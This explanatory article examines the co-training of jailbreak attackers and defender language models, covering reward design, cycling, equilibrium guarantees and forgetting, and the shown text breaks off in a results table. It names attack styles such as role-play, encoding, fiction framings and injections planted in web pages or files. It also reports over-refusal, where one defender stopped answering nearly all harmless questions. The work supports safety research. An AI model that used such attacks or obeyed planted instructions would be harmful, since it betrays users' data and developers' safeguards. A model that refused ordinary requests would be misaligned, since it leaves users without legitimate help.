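# Convergence, cycling and forgetting in co-evolving jailbreak attackers and defenders

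## What does it mean to train an attacker and a defender together?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse certain requests, for example requests for help building a weapon. Users keep finding wordings that get past these refusals. Adversarial co-training is one way to make a model more resistant to such attacks. Developers train a second model, the attacker, to write attacks, and train the original model, the defender, to withstand them. Each model adapts to the other during training.

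The older practice is to train the defender on a fixed collection of attacks that human testers ("red-teamers") wrote or a program generated in advance. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-Red*, a paper from OpenAI, that such collections are too small, and that a model soon overfits to their patterns and stays vulnerable to an adversary who adapts. An attacker that keeps learning should, in principle, continue to produce attacks the defender has not seen.

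### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to withhold. A simple attempt is to ask for working malware as part of a short story.

A prompt injection gets a model to follow instructions from someone who has no authority to give them. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a developer tells the model never to reveal a PIN, and the user writes a message that makes the model reveal it. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants an instruction in a web page, email or file that the model will read while working for somebody else. The planted text might tell the model to send that person's private documents to an outside address. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, attributes this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, a flaw similar to the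 one behind SQL injection attacks on databases.

The terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" overlap in use. NIST classifies jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, which come from the system's main user, and also describes jailbreaks that work by overriding a developer's instructions. The software developer Willison (2024) complained that people often write "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking.

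Evidence on both jailbreaks and injections is useful here because the training procedure is nearly the same, and because the largest documented co-training run dealt mostly with injections. For direct injections, Wallace and colleagues can often use a short program to tell whether an attack has worked, by checking whether the PIN appears in the output, while for jailbreaks they need a model to grade how harmful an answer is. So a finding about how an attacker and a defender adapt to each other may well carry over from injections to jailbreaks, but we should not expect a particular success rate to do so.

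### One round, step by step

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a good worked example of training a jailbreak attacker and a defender together.

Each round starts with a seed, a short, undisguised request from a stored list of 26,000. One harmful seed is a request for a program that deletes government files. The attacker receives the seed with an instruction to disguise it. It reasons privately and then rewrites the request, and the defender receives only the rewritten version. The defender also reasons privately before it answers.

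A judge then scores the exchange. The judge is a third model, trained beforehand as a classifier, and it does not change during the run. Here it gives three yes-or-no labels: whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. A fixed rule turns the labels into rewards. Write *h* for the amount at stake on harmfulness and *f* for the amount at stake on refusal, both positive:

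| Rewritten request | Defender's answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +*h* + *f* | −*h* − *f* |
| Harmful | Gives harmful content | −*h* − *f* | +*h* + *f* |
| Harmful | Neither refuses nor gives harmful content | +*h* − *f* | −*h* + *f* |
| Harmless | Helps, harmlessly | +*h* + *f* | −*h* − *f* |
| Harmless | Refuses | +*h* − *f* | −*h* + *f* |

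In every row the two rewards sum to zero, so whatever one side gains the other loses. Liu and colleagues also add some smaller reward terms that are not part of this zero-sum game. One rewards the attacker for keeping the seed's intent, so that a harmful seed stays harmful after rewriting and the defender keeps seeing a balanced mix of harmful and harmless prompts.

The last step is the reinforcement-learning update, which makes outputs that earned more than usual more probable and outputs that earned less than usual less probable. The version that Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, use is easy to write down. The defender produces a group of *G* different answers to the same attack, the judge's labels give each answer a reward $r_i$, and each answer's "advantage" is

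$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around that average.

Suppose four answers earn 1, 1, 1 and −1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each good answer an advantage of about 0.6 and the bad one about −1.7. The update pushes the model away from the bad answer and slightly towards the good ones, while a penalty term keeps it from drifting far from a reference copy of itself. The attacker's update works the same way, but uses a group of rewrites of one seed instead of a group of answers.

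If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. A defender therefore learns nothing from an attack that it always blocks or one that always gets through in the same way. The attacks worth training on are those that work some of the time, and these change as the defender improves, which is much of the practical reason to train the attacker too.

The middle of the round is different for an indirect prompt injection. In the setup of Wallace and colleagues, the program pauses the defender partway through a job such as searching the web, lets the attacker replace one tool result or edit some unprivileged files, and then resumes the job. The attacker may test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. The attacker's reward depends on whether the attack reached its goal within the rules, and the defender's reward depends on whether it resisted the attack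 and finished the original job.

### Reading the score

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that a judge scores as making the defender misbehave. The rate depends on how one counts attempts. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues count a test case as broken if at least one of several attacks on it succeeds, which gives a rate at least as high as the average over single attempts.

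The measured improvement depends even more on the judge. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), an early attack-and-patch system, used one automatic safety scorer both to select training data and to measure the result. According to that scorer, the share of unsafe answers on *MART*'s own adversarial test prompts fell from 31.4% without the safety training to 4.8% after it, a drop of about 85%. According to human annotators, it fell from 17.2% to 8.0%, a drop of about 54%.

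Researchers also have to specify which attacker and defender an ASR refers to, since both keep changing. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. An attacker checkpoint from late in a run may do well against an early defender checkpoint and badly against a late one, so a fall in ASR to 10% means little without knowing which attacker was tested against which defender.

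### Why harmless requests go into the mix

A defender rewarded only for blocking attacks can win by refusing everything. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and it can be extreme. Liu and colleagues compared their system with LLM-LAT, a different safety-training method, on Llama-3.1-8B. LLM-LAT removed nearly all harmful answers, but the share of harmless test questions the model would answer fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

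This is why half of the seeds in Self-RedTeam are harmless. Many of them copy the form of a harmful one, such as a request for a program that *reads* public government files. The attacker makes these look suspicious without making them harmful, and it wins if the defender refuses. Wen and colleagues also train on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests and penalise refusals of the harmless ones. Ge and colleagues addressed the same problem by keeping an answer for training only if it scored well on both helpfulness and safety. They left out a flat refusal to write an insulting tweet because it scored only 0.27 for helpfulness, despite scoring 0.91 for safety.

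A lower attack success rate (ASR) alone does not show that a defender has got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so *Reflections and Fragments* (2026), which trains against attacks spread over several turns of conversation, also reports refusals of harmless requests. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the public announcement of the work by Wallace and colleagues, likewise acknowledges that a model which does less is naturally harder to attack, and does not count this as useful robustness.

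### Taking turns or training at once, with two models or one

Wen and colleagues train the two sides in turns. They freeze the attacker and update the defender for a number of steps, then freeze the defender and update the attacker, and repeat. The side being trained faces a fixed opponent, so during its turn it has an ordinary optimisation problem. The drawback is that it adapts to an opponent that is about to change. In simultaneous training, which Self-RedTeam and GPT-Red use, both sides learn from the same exchanges, and neither faces a fixed opponent.

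The attacker and defender can also be either two models or one. In Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both roles, with a different instruction for each, and *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) describes another system of this type. One model takes less memory than two, and it may also be a well-informed attacker. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) expected a large overlap between the faults a model has and the faults it can find when it plays the attacker. But such an attacker may be limited to attacks its base model can come up with, as *Be Your Own Red Teamer* acknowledges.

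Another objection to the single model, from Wen and colleagues, is that the two roles have opposite goals, so their updates pull the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) in conflicting directions. Liu and colleagues met a version of this problem and found it critical to normalise the advantages for each role separately. Using two models avoids the conflict, but when Wen and colleagues asked an ordinary safety-trained model to act as the attacker, it mostly refused to rewrite harmful requests. They had to train it on worked examples of disguised requests before the contest could begin. Keeping the attacker separate also has a security benefit, since OpenAI can hold GPT-Red back and release only the models that trained against its attacks.

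### How the method developed

Perez and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, trained only the attacker. Their target was a fixed chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier rewarded the attacker whenever the chatbot's reply was offensive. The most aggressive version drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Narrowing to a few kinds of attack when others would also work is called strategy collapse. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports that co-training with the group-based update described above also tends to reduce the variety of attacks. Perez and colleagues suggested training both models jointly to find and fix failures repeatedly. In 2023, Ge and colleagues at Meta tried a limited version of this, with four alternating rounds of attack and patching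 that used supervised fine-tuning (training on selected examples) and no reinforcement learning. They stopped when only about 10% of the attacker's new prompts still produced unsafe answers and useful training examples had become scarce. They did not conclude that no attacks were left, and thought further gains would need outside attack methods or human testers. Self-RedTeam, first released in 2025, trained both roles online, on attacks the model had only just generated. In 2026 OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a whole population of defenders, with roughly the computing power it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a production model. The finished GPT-Red then supplied attacks for training GPT-5.6, the publicly released model, which was not one of the defenders GPT-Red had trained against.

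All these systems are built in the hope that each side will give the other increasingly hard practice. Once the defender learns to block obvious attacks, the attacker has to find subtler ones, which the defender then trains on. OpenAI calls this a flywheel and expects that training against more robust models will produce stronger attackers.

The hope is that progress lasts, with later defenders blocking the attacks that earlier ones blocked as well as new ones. But the same procedure can also produce cycling, where attacker and defender return to earlier strategies without lasting gain for either. For example, a defender may learn to see through fictional framings, so the attacker switches to posing as an administrator. The defender adjusts to that, and the attacker finds that fiction works again. When a defender becomes vulnerable again to an attack it had learned to block, this is called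 forgetting. Forgetting can also happen without cycling, if the attacker never retries the old attack. The training scores then don't reveal the loss, and it may go unnoticed until a user tries an old jailbreak.

If the attacker rarely beats the defender after thousands of these rounds, is the defender now hard for anyone to break, or has it only learned to resist that particular attacker?

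## Why might the two models go round in circles?

Two learners can improve against each other at every step and still end up where they began. Evolutionary biology has a similar idea, the Red Queen hypothesis, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that one must run as fast as possible just to stay in place. In 1973 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen reported that, within a given group of organisms in the fossil record, long-established species and genera were about as likely to die out as young ones. If they had been getting steadily better at surviving, the older ones should have been less likely to die out. Van Valen proposed that a species has to keep adapting just to keep the same chance of surviving, because the species around it are evolving too.

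In competitive coevolution, computer scientists evolve programs or robots against each other. Like the developers who co-train language models, they hope for an arms race. Danny Hillis had some success in 1990, when he evolved sorting programs alongside test cases that evolved to defeat them. But when Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano evolved predator and prey robots in 1998, they concluded that a robot could sometimes do better with a simple, easily changed strategy that suited its current opponents than with a complex one that worked against many.

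The training score alone is not enough to tell whether the two models are improving or cycling. If the attack success rate stays at 30% throughout a run, both models may be improving at the same pace, or they may be cycling. In the first case, the final defender will easily block the attackers from early in the run, but in the second it may not.

### Three attacks and one guard

An invented example shows how a cycle can start. Suppose the attacker has three kinds of attack. It can ask the model to play a character who has no rules (role-play), write the request in a cipher or Morse code (encoding), or translate it (foreign language). All three are among the 20 ways of rewriting a request that Wen and colleagues taught their attacker before the contest began. Suppose also that the defender can guard against only one kind at a time, and that attacks of that kind succeed 5% of the time while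 the others succeed 60% of the time.

A best response is the strategy that does best against whatever the opponent is doing at the moment. Let the two sides take turns, each switching to its best response:

| Move | Attack in use | Attack guarded | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Role-play | Role-play | 5% |
| 1. Attacker switches | Encoding | Role-play | 60% |
| 2. Defender switches | Encoding | Encoding | 5% |
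| 3. Attacker switches | Foreign language | Encoding | 60% |
| 4. Defender switches | Foreign language | Foreign language | 5% |
| 5. Attacker switches | Role-play | Foreign language | 60% |
| 6. Defender switches | Role-play | Role-play | 5% |

After six moves both sides are back at the start, although neither side ever had a better move available. The attacker always has two equally good attacks to choose from, and choosing the other one would change the order of the cycle without stopping it. Testing the defender only after its own moves would give 5% every time.

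The cycle exists because no guard is better than the others overall. Guarding against encoding stops the encoding attack but not the role-play attack, and guarding against role-play does the reverse. Game theorists call this non-transitivity because A beats B and B beats C, but A does not beat C, as in rock-paper-scissors.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may choose among their strategies at random. The three-attack game has no equilibrium without randomness. If the defender is guarding against the attack in use, the attacker gains by switching, and if the defender is guarding against a different attack, the defender gains by switching.

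If both sides can randomize, the defender's equilibrium strategy is to guard each attack a third of the time, which holds the success rate of all three to about 41.7%. An attack guarded with probability *p* succeeds with probability 0.60 − 0.55*p*. The three guarding probabilities add up to 1, so under any strategy at least one attack is guarded a third of the time or less and succeeds at least 41.7% of the time. If the defender instead guards role-play half the time and the others a quarter each, encoding and foreign language succeed about 46% of the time, and the attacker will use those.

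So the two sides could stop cycling while the defender still lets through two attacks in five. An equilibrium makes the defender secure only if a good defence is available to it.

Now suppose the defender can also learn a broad defence, perhaps by working out the intent behind a request, whatever its form. This holds every attack to a 10% success rate. The attacker then gains nothing by switching attacks, and the cycle can end.

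However, while the attacker uses only role-play, guarding role-play alone gives an ASR of 5%, which is better than the broad defence's 10%. A defender that trains only on the current attack will give up the broad defence for the narrow one, and the cycle will resume. Nolfi and Floreano described much the same problem in their robots. If role-play makes up a share *q* of the attacks, the narrow guard lets through 0.60 − 0.55*q* overall, which is more than 10% whenever *q* is below 10/11. The broad defence is therefore better when more than about one attack in eleven is of another kind. Cycling depends on whether training can find a general defence and on whether the training attacks are varied enough to make it worth keeping.

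*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) analyses an idealised defender that can set its answer to each prompt separately. The best answer to a prompt then does not depend on how often the attacker sends it, and improving one answer never makes another worse. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that blocks one attack can change its responses to others. The ideal answer in this analysis may also depend on the original request and on whether it was harmful, neither of which a real defender is given.

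### Small steps can circle too

Models can also circle when they move in small steps instead of the large jumps in the table. Each training update changes a model only slightly, and Wen and colleagues switch sides after every 15 updates, so neither model has time to reach a full best response.

Take only role-play and encoding. The defender guards encoding with probability ½ + *x* and role-play with probability ½ − *x*. The attacker uses role-play with probability ½ + *y* and encoding with probability ½ − *y*. Adding up the four combinations gives

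$$\text{ASR} = 0.325 + 1.1\,xy$$

The attacker gains when *xy* rises and the defender gains when it falls. At *x* = *y* = 0 neither can gain by moving alone, so that point is the equilibrium. Now leave out the constants, treat the payoff as simply *xy*, and let both sides take a step of size *h* in the direction that helps them, at the same moment:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - h\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + h\,x_t$$

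To see how far the pair is from equilibrium, square both equations and add them. The terms −2*hxy* and +2*hxy* cancel, which leaves

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1 + h^2)\,(x_t^2 + y_t^2)$$

The squared distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of 1 + *h*² at every step. With *h* = 0.1, the pair circles the equilibrium once in about 63 steps, and after 100 steps it is 1.64 times as far away as at the start. A smaller *h* makes the spiral widen more slowly, but it never turns inwards. In the attack game, the probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so the spiral widens until it reaches the edge of that range, where the two sides jump between extremes much as they do in the table.

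If the sides take turns instead, with the attacker responding to the defender's new position, the quantity *x*² + *y*² − *hxy* stays constant. The pair then keeps going round a closed loop, neither approaching the equilibrium nor drifting away. In this simple game, the models circle under both simultaneous and alternating training, but the circle widens only when training is simultaneous.

A pull towards a fixed point changes the outcome. Suppose each step also shrinks *x* and *y* by 1%. With *h* = 0.1, the squared distance now falls by about 1% per step, and after 100 steps the pair is at 61% of its original distance. Many training systems include a similar pull, a penalty that keeps a model close to a reference copy of itself. Liu and colleagues set its strength to 0.01, while Wen and colleagues set it to zero. We cannot convert these strengths into shrink rates in the toy game, so we cannot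 use them to predict which system is more likely to cycle. The penalty also has a drawback, because it pulls towards the reference model, which is at the equilibrium in the toy game but will not be in a real run.

### Why the average can settle when the latest strategy does not

Even when the two sides circle for ever, their average position can come to rest. In the *xy* game the defender's step is $x_{t+1} - x_t = -h\,y_t$. Adding up *T* of these steps, everything on the left cancels except the first and last positions, so the average value of *y* is

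$$\bar{y} = \frac{x_0 - x_T}{h\,T}$$

If the pair stays on a loop, the numerator stays bounded, so the average shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. The same holds for *x*. After 1,000 alternating steps of size 0.1, both averages are at most about 2% as far from equilibrium as the starting point was, but *x* and *y* still swing as widely as they did at the start.

The mathematician George Brown used a similar idea in a method for solving games, now called fictitious play. In each round, each player makes the best response to everything the opponent has done so far, instead of to its latest move. In the three-attack game, the defender guards the attack it has seen most often, and the attacker uses the attack that the defender has guarded least often. If the attacker overuses one attack, the defender guards against it until it stops working. Both players keep changing their choices, but over many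 rounds the defender guards each attack about a third of the time.

Brown conjectured that this works in general, and *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (Robinson, 1951) proved it for every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) restates the result in terms of exploitability, the most an opponent could gain against a fixed strategy. The exploitability of each player's average strategy goes to zero.

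For language models, playing the average strategy would mean picking a past checkpoint at random for each conversation. Robinson's proof does not cover averaging the checkpoints' weights, which is a different operation. Developers normally release one checkpoint, often the latest, and the theorem does not guarantee anything about that checkpoint. The theorem is still a reason to train each side against a store of past opponents, as some systems do.

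Convergence may also be very slow. Researchers measure it by the duality gap, the sum of what the two players could gain by responding perfectly to each other's averages. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that after *t* rounds the gap is at most proportional to $t^{-1/2}$, so that halving it takes four times as many rounds. This holds for games with the structure of the three-attack example, if the players settle ties by a fixed rule. But *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) proves that no such rate holds for all zero-sum games. It starts from rock-paper-scissors and builds a series of larger games, in which the gap shrinks more slowly as the games get larger. In one with 76 options per player, the gap shrinks as $t^{-1/8}$, and halving it takes 256 times as many rounds. These games were designed to be slow, and there is no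 reason to think that jailbreaking resembles them. Still, an attacker that writes free text has far more than 76 options, and the theory doesn't guarantee that a few hundred training updates are enough.

Robinson's theorem also requires a zero-sum game. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), a set of lecture notes, describes a variant of rock-paper-scissors that Lloyd Shapley found in 1964, which is not zero-sum and in which fictitious play never reaches an equilibrium. Paulus and colleagues argue that safety training should not be zero-sum. If the attacker wins whenever the defender loses, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. They instead reward the attacker for getting harmful requests answered and harmless ones refused, so it gets no credit for gibberish. This is probably better training for the defender,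 but Robinson's theorem no longer applies because the game is not zero-sum.

### How much of the game is a cycle?

Few contests are as purely cyclic as the three-attack game. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, showed how to separate the part of a game that rewards general strength from the part that goes in circles. Let $\phi(v, w)$ be the margin by which player *v* beats player *w*. Then

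$$\phi(v, w) = f(v) - f(w) + c(v, w)$$

The rating *f* is a player's average margin against all opponents. The remainder *c* is the cyclic part, in which every player's wins and losses cancel out.

Suppose checkpoint A beats B by 30 points, B beats C by 30, and A and C draw. If we count each checkpoint as drawing with itself, their average margins are 10, 0 and −10. With these averages as ratings, A should beat B by 10, B should beat C by 10, and A should beat C by 20. Subtracting these predicted margins from the actual ones leaves a pure cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 20 points, which is at least as large as any difference in strength.

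The method needs a symmetric game, in which any player can meet any other on equal terms. Balduzzi and colleagues exclude asymmetric contests, such as predator against prey, from their analysis. A system like Self-RedTeam, where one model plays both roles, can be treated as a symmetric game if two checkpoints attack each other and the margin is the difference between their success rates.

Training against the latest opponent works well when *f* dominates, because a checkpoint that beats its predecessor will usually beat the earlier ones too. When *c* is large, a checkpoint can improve against one opponent while getting worse against another. Testing a few checkpoints may not reveal this. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a player that looks worse than the rest may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has tested. For example, someone who had seen only rock and paper, and not scissors,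 would conclude that paper is the stronger move.

The size of the cyclic part may also change with skill. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that many games have the shape of a spinning top, with strength as the height and the amount of cycling as the width. There are few ways to play extremely badly or extremely well, and many ways to be mediocre. They found this shape in all nine games they tested. They also proved that the middle can be very wide in Go, which contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, because players can use their early moves as a code to identify each other and then win or lose on purpose. Few people would play like that, but *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in human games, with the most cycling at middling ratings.

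If jailbreaking had this shape, attacker and defender would cycle most in the middle of training and settle down as both got better. But the analogy is weak. The proof about long cycles requires both players to exchange information before the outcome is decided, and in a single-turn jailbreak the defender's first answer decides it. More importantly, the top is narrow only if the best strategies beat nearly everything else. Czarnecki and colleagues exclude plain rock-paper-scissors because nobody can get better at it in a way that works against every opponent. Whether jailbreaking would settle down therefore depends on whether a general defence exists and whether training can find it.

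### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Liu and colleagues justify Self-RedTeam with a theorem: if the attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to every prompt is safe according to the reward model. They prove it for a simplified, zero-sum version of their game, in which an unsafe response earns the defender −1 and a safe one earns 0 or more.

Suppose the equilibrium defender responded unsafely to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's reward to −1. At an equilibrium the attacker is already doing as well as it can, so the defender's reward must be −1 there too. But the defender could earn at least 0 by refusing everything, so the pair was not at an equilibrium.

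The theorem's result depends on the option of refusing, which corresponds to the broad defence in the three-attack game. Without the broad defence, that game still has an equilibrium, but 42% of attacks succeed there. The theorem rules this out by assuming that a response safe against every attack is always available.

The assumption is true for a defender that may refuse everything, but Self-RedTeam penalises refusals of harmless requests. Liu and colleagues treat this as a restriction on which defenders are allowed, and they hold that the theorem carries over unchanged. However, the proof uses a defender that always refuses, which breaks the restriction. The proof therefore needs another fallback, a defender that helps with harmless requests and still responds safely to every harmful one the attacker sends, however well disguised. The training was supposed to produce such a defender, so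 assuming that one exists makes the theorem much weaker.

Wen and colleagues also object that the theorem guarantees safety only on average. A defender's answers usually vary somewhat at random, and good answers can make up for bad ones. If a helpful answer earns +1 and an unsafe one −1, a defender that gave each half the time would still average 0. They propose a stricter condition, subgame-perfect equilibrium, under which the defender must respond as well as possible to each prompt separately, including prompts the attacker never sends. If a safe fallback exists for each prompt, every answer the defender might produce is then safe. They acknowledge that computing this equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for language models, and their training only approximates it. The defender learns only from prompts it receives, so the training doesn't directly enforce good answers to other prompts.

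Neither theorem shows that training reaches an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues say so about theirs. They find it encouraging that their defender's rate of harmless responses against its own attacker levels off near 100%. A steady rate is evidence against the kind of back-and-forth in the table, but a weak attacker would produce it too.

The guarantee also covers only attacks that the training attacker can produce. Liu and colleagues limit their guarantee to a set of permitted attackers, and Paulus and colleagues concentrate on attacks in readable language, leaving strings of gibberish to separate filters. Suppose that the attacker in the three-attack game cannot write in foreign languages, and that the defender has learned to hold the success rate of role-play and encoding attacks to 10%, while foreign-language attacks still succeed 60% of the time. If the attacker mixes its two attacks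 evenly, this is an equilibrium, because the attacker has nothing better to try and the defender would do worse by guarding against either attack alone. The ASR in training stays at 10% and does not reflect the defender's weakness to foreign-language attacks.

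## How does a defender forget attacks it once blocked?

The training scores can also hide a weakness to attacks that the attacker used to write and has since given up.

### How a defence wears away

Suppose the defender has just learned to block role-play. Role-play rewrites now get less reward than other rewrites of the same seed, so each update makes the attacker less likely to produce them. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) recorded a similar shift over two rounds of jailbreak training in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*. Fictional scenarios and role-play made up about a quarter of the attacker's successful strategies in the first round, more than any other category. After the defender had trained on those attacks, the share fell below 5%. The count covers only successes, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from the attacker trying role-play less and how much came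 from role-play failing more often. Wang and colleagues prompt the attacker to analyse its failures but fine-tune it only on its successes, so a kind of attack that stops working adds nothing new to the fine-tuning data, whether or not the attacker keeps trying it.

When the attacker stops using one kind of attack, the defender stops seeing it in training. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains a jailbreak attacker and a defender in turns. Each defender turn has 15 steps with 64 newly written prompts per step, or 960 prompts in all. If role-play attacks make up 10% of these prompts, the defender sees about 96 of them in a turn, but if the share falls to 0.1%, it sees about one.

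The defender needs to keep training on attacks it already blocks well, because this corrects small lapses. Under the group-based update, it learns from an attack only when its answers to that attack earn different rewards. Yu and colleagues use four answers per attack. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, about 4% of groups contain both a good and a bad answer. If the defence weakens and the attack succeeds 30% of the time, about 75% of groups do, and the updates push the success rate back down. Once the attacker stops using the attack, this correction ends, and the success rate can climb to 30% or higher without affecting any reward.

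The harmless requests in the training mix can weaken the defence. In an invented example, the defender scores each prompt by adding up the weights of whichever of these features it has: a fictional setting (weight 1), a dangerous topic (weight 1) and a request for working instructions (weight 0.2). The defender refuses if the score is above 1.5.

| Prompt | Features | Score at first | Score after updates |
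|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play attack | All three | 2.2 (refuses) | 1.4 (answers) |
| Harmless crime story | Setting and topic | 2.0 (refuses) | 1.2 (answers) |

The defender loses reward when it refuses the crime story, so training lowers the two weights that caused the refusal. When both have fallen to 0.6, the defender answers the story, but it also answers the role-play attack. If role-play attacks had still been arriving, training on them would have raised the third weight, the only one that separates the attack from the story. With a third weight of 1, the attack would score 2.2 after the same updates, and the defender would still refuse it.

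More generally, write a prompt's features as a vector *u* and its score as *w*·*u*. An update of size $\eta$ that lowers the score of another prompt *z* changes the weights by $-\eta z$, and so changes the score of *u* by

$$\Delta s(u) = -\eta\,(u \cdot z)$$

The more two prompts have in common, the more an update on one changes the defender's response to the other. An update that teaches the defender to refuse a new attack has the opposite sign, so it will usually strengthen the defence against similar old attacks. But features inside a real network can take negative values, and then learning to refuse the new attack can make the defender less likely to refuse the old one. A language model is far more complicated than this example, but it also uses the same weights for many prompts.

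Researchers in continual learning, the study of models that learn tasks one after another, call a severe loss of earlier skills catastrophic forgetting. In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) studied image classifiers that learn, for example, the handwritten digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, with little or no access to the earlier images. They describe a trade-off between forgetting and "intransigence", the inability to learn something new. Keeping a model's weights close to their old values reduces forgetting but makes new tasks harder to learn. They also note that the problem is much harder when the model isn't told which task an image belongs to. A jailbreak defender is always in that position, because prompts don't come labelled as encoded requests, role-play attacks or harmless stories.

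Co-training differs from these experiments in two ways, one that could increase forgetting and one that could reduce it. First, the digits arrive in a fixed order, while an attacker shifts towards the attacks the defender currently handles worst. Second, jailbreaks have more in common than digits do. Most of them require the defender to recognise a harmful request under a disguise, so practice against a new disguise may also help with an old one. Chaudhry and colleagues call this positive backward transfer, and if it is strong enough, the defender may not forget at all.

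### Relapse without a cycle

In the three-attack game, the defender gave up its guard against role-play because it could hold only one guard at a time, and the attacker eventually returned to role-play. By contrast, a defender that forgets may be able to block every attack and lose one defence only because nothing in training maintains it, and the attacker may never exploit the loss.

Whether the attacker returns to an old attack depends on how often it still tries that attack. With 15 steps per turn, 64 seeds per step and four rewrites per seed, it writes 3,840 attacks per turn. If it still uses role-play 0.1% of the time, about four of these will be role-play. When they succeed more often than other rewrites of the same seeds, the update makes role-play more common, the defender has to learn to block it again, and the pair has completed a cycle. But if role-play's probability has fallen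 to one in a million, the attacker will try it about once in 260 turns. Yu and colleagues' run has ten rounds, so it would probably end with the weakness still in the model.

Forgetting and limited capacity also call for different remedies. A defender that forgets because it no longer trains on old attacks may keep its defences if developers mix those attacks back in, but one that lacks the capacity to block both attacks would lose one defence by training on the other. The two causes can be hard to tell apart from outside. Chaudhry and colleagues note that when a model forgets less only by learning less, either its capacity is full or the training method uses that capacity badly.

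### Two measures of forgetting

Yu and colleagues define forgetting by going back to attacks that worked at an earlier time $t_0$ and comparing their success rates then and now:

$$F(t_0, t) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in H_{t_0}}\left[\mathrm{ASR}_t(x) - \mathrm{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\right]$$

$H_{t_0}$ is the set of attacks that the attacker wrote at $t_0$ and succeeded with against the defender at that time. $\mathrm{ASR}_t(x)$ is the probability that attack *x* gets an unsafe answer from the defender at time *t*, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the set. The defender counts as having forgotten if *F* is above a small positive tolerance.

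Chaudhry and colleagues compare a model's current accuracy on a task with the best accuracy it ever had on that task. If $a_l$ is the accuracy after training stage *l*, forgetting at stage *k* is

$$f_k = \max_{l<k} a_l - a_k$$

We can define a defender's accuracy as the share of attempts it blocks, which is 1 minus the ASR. The measure then equals the current ASR minus the lowest earlier ASR.

The two can disagree completely. Suppose an attack succeeds 80% of the time when the attacker finds it. The defender trains on it, and later the attack recovers:

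| Time | ASR | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker finds the attack | 80% | 20% |
| Defender has trained on it | 10% | 90% |
| Many updates later | 50% | 50% |

DACE's statistic, with $t_0$ at the time the attacker found the attack, is 50 − 80 = −30 points, which counts as no forgetting. The continual-learning measure is 90 − 50 = +40 points. The first shows whether the defender is worse off than before it trained on the attack, while the second shows how much of its best protection it has lost. The second is the better measure of whether a defender relapses.

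DACE's statistic is poorly suited to detecting relapse. An attack that always worked at $t_0$ can never raise *F* above zero, even if the defender learns to block it perfectly and then loses the defence entirely. Moving $t_0$ to just after training would give +40 points for the attack in the table, but the definition includes only attacks that succeeded at $t_0$, and by then the defender was blocking this one nine times out of ten.

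The continual-learning measure can overstate forgetting because it compares the current result with the best of many noisy earlier ones. Suppose an attack's true success rate stays at 10%, and researchers try it 100 times against each of ten earlier checkpoints. On average, the lowest of the ten measured rates will be about 4 points too low by chance, so the measure will show about 4 points of forgetting that never happened. Researchers can avoid this by using one set of attempts to choose the best checkpoint and another to measure the attack's success rate against it.

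Neither measure replaces the ASR. A defender that lets an attack through 80% of the time from beginning to end scores zero for forgetting on both, because its protection never declined.

### Where researchers have measured relapse

To measure relapse directly, researchers need to save attacks that the defender learned to block, and try them again later. Yu and colleagues come close. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, for 300 steps and stored successful jailbreaks along the way. They then ran 4,000 stored attacks from around each of three points in training against the final defender. The full system mixes stored attacks into the defender's training, which is called replay, and pays the attacker for using varied strategies. Other runs left out one of these components:

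| Run | ASR of attacks from step 100 | From step 200 | From step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 7.3% | 7.8% | 8.1% |
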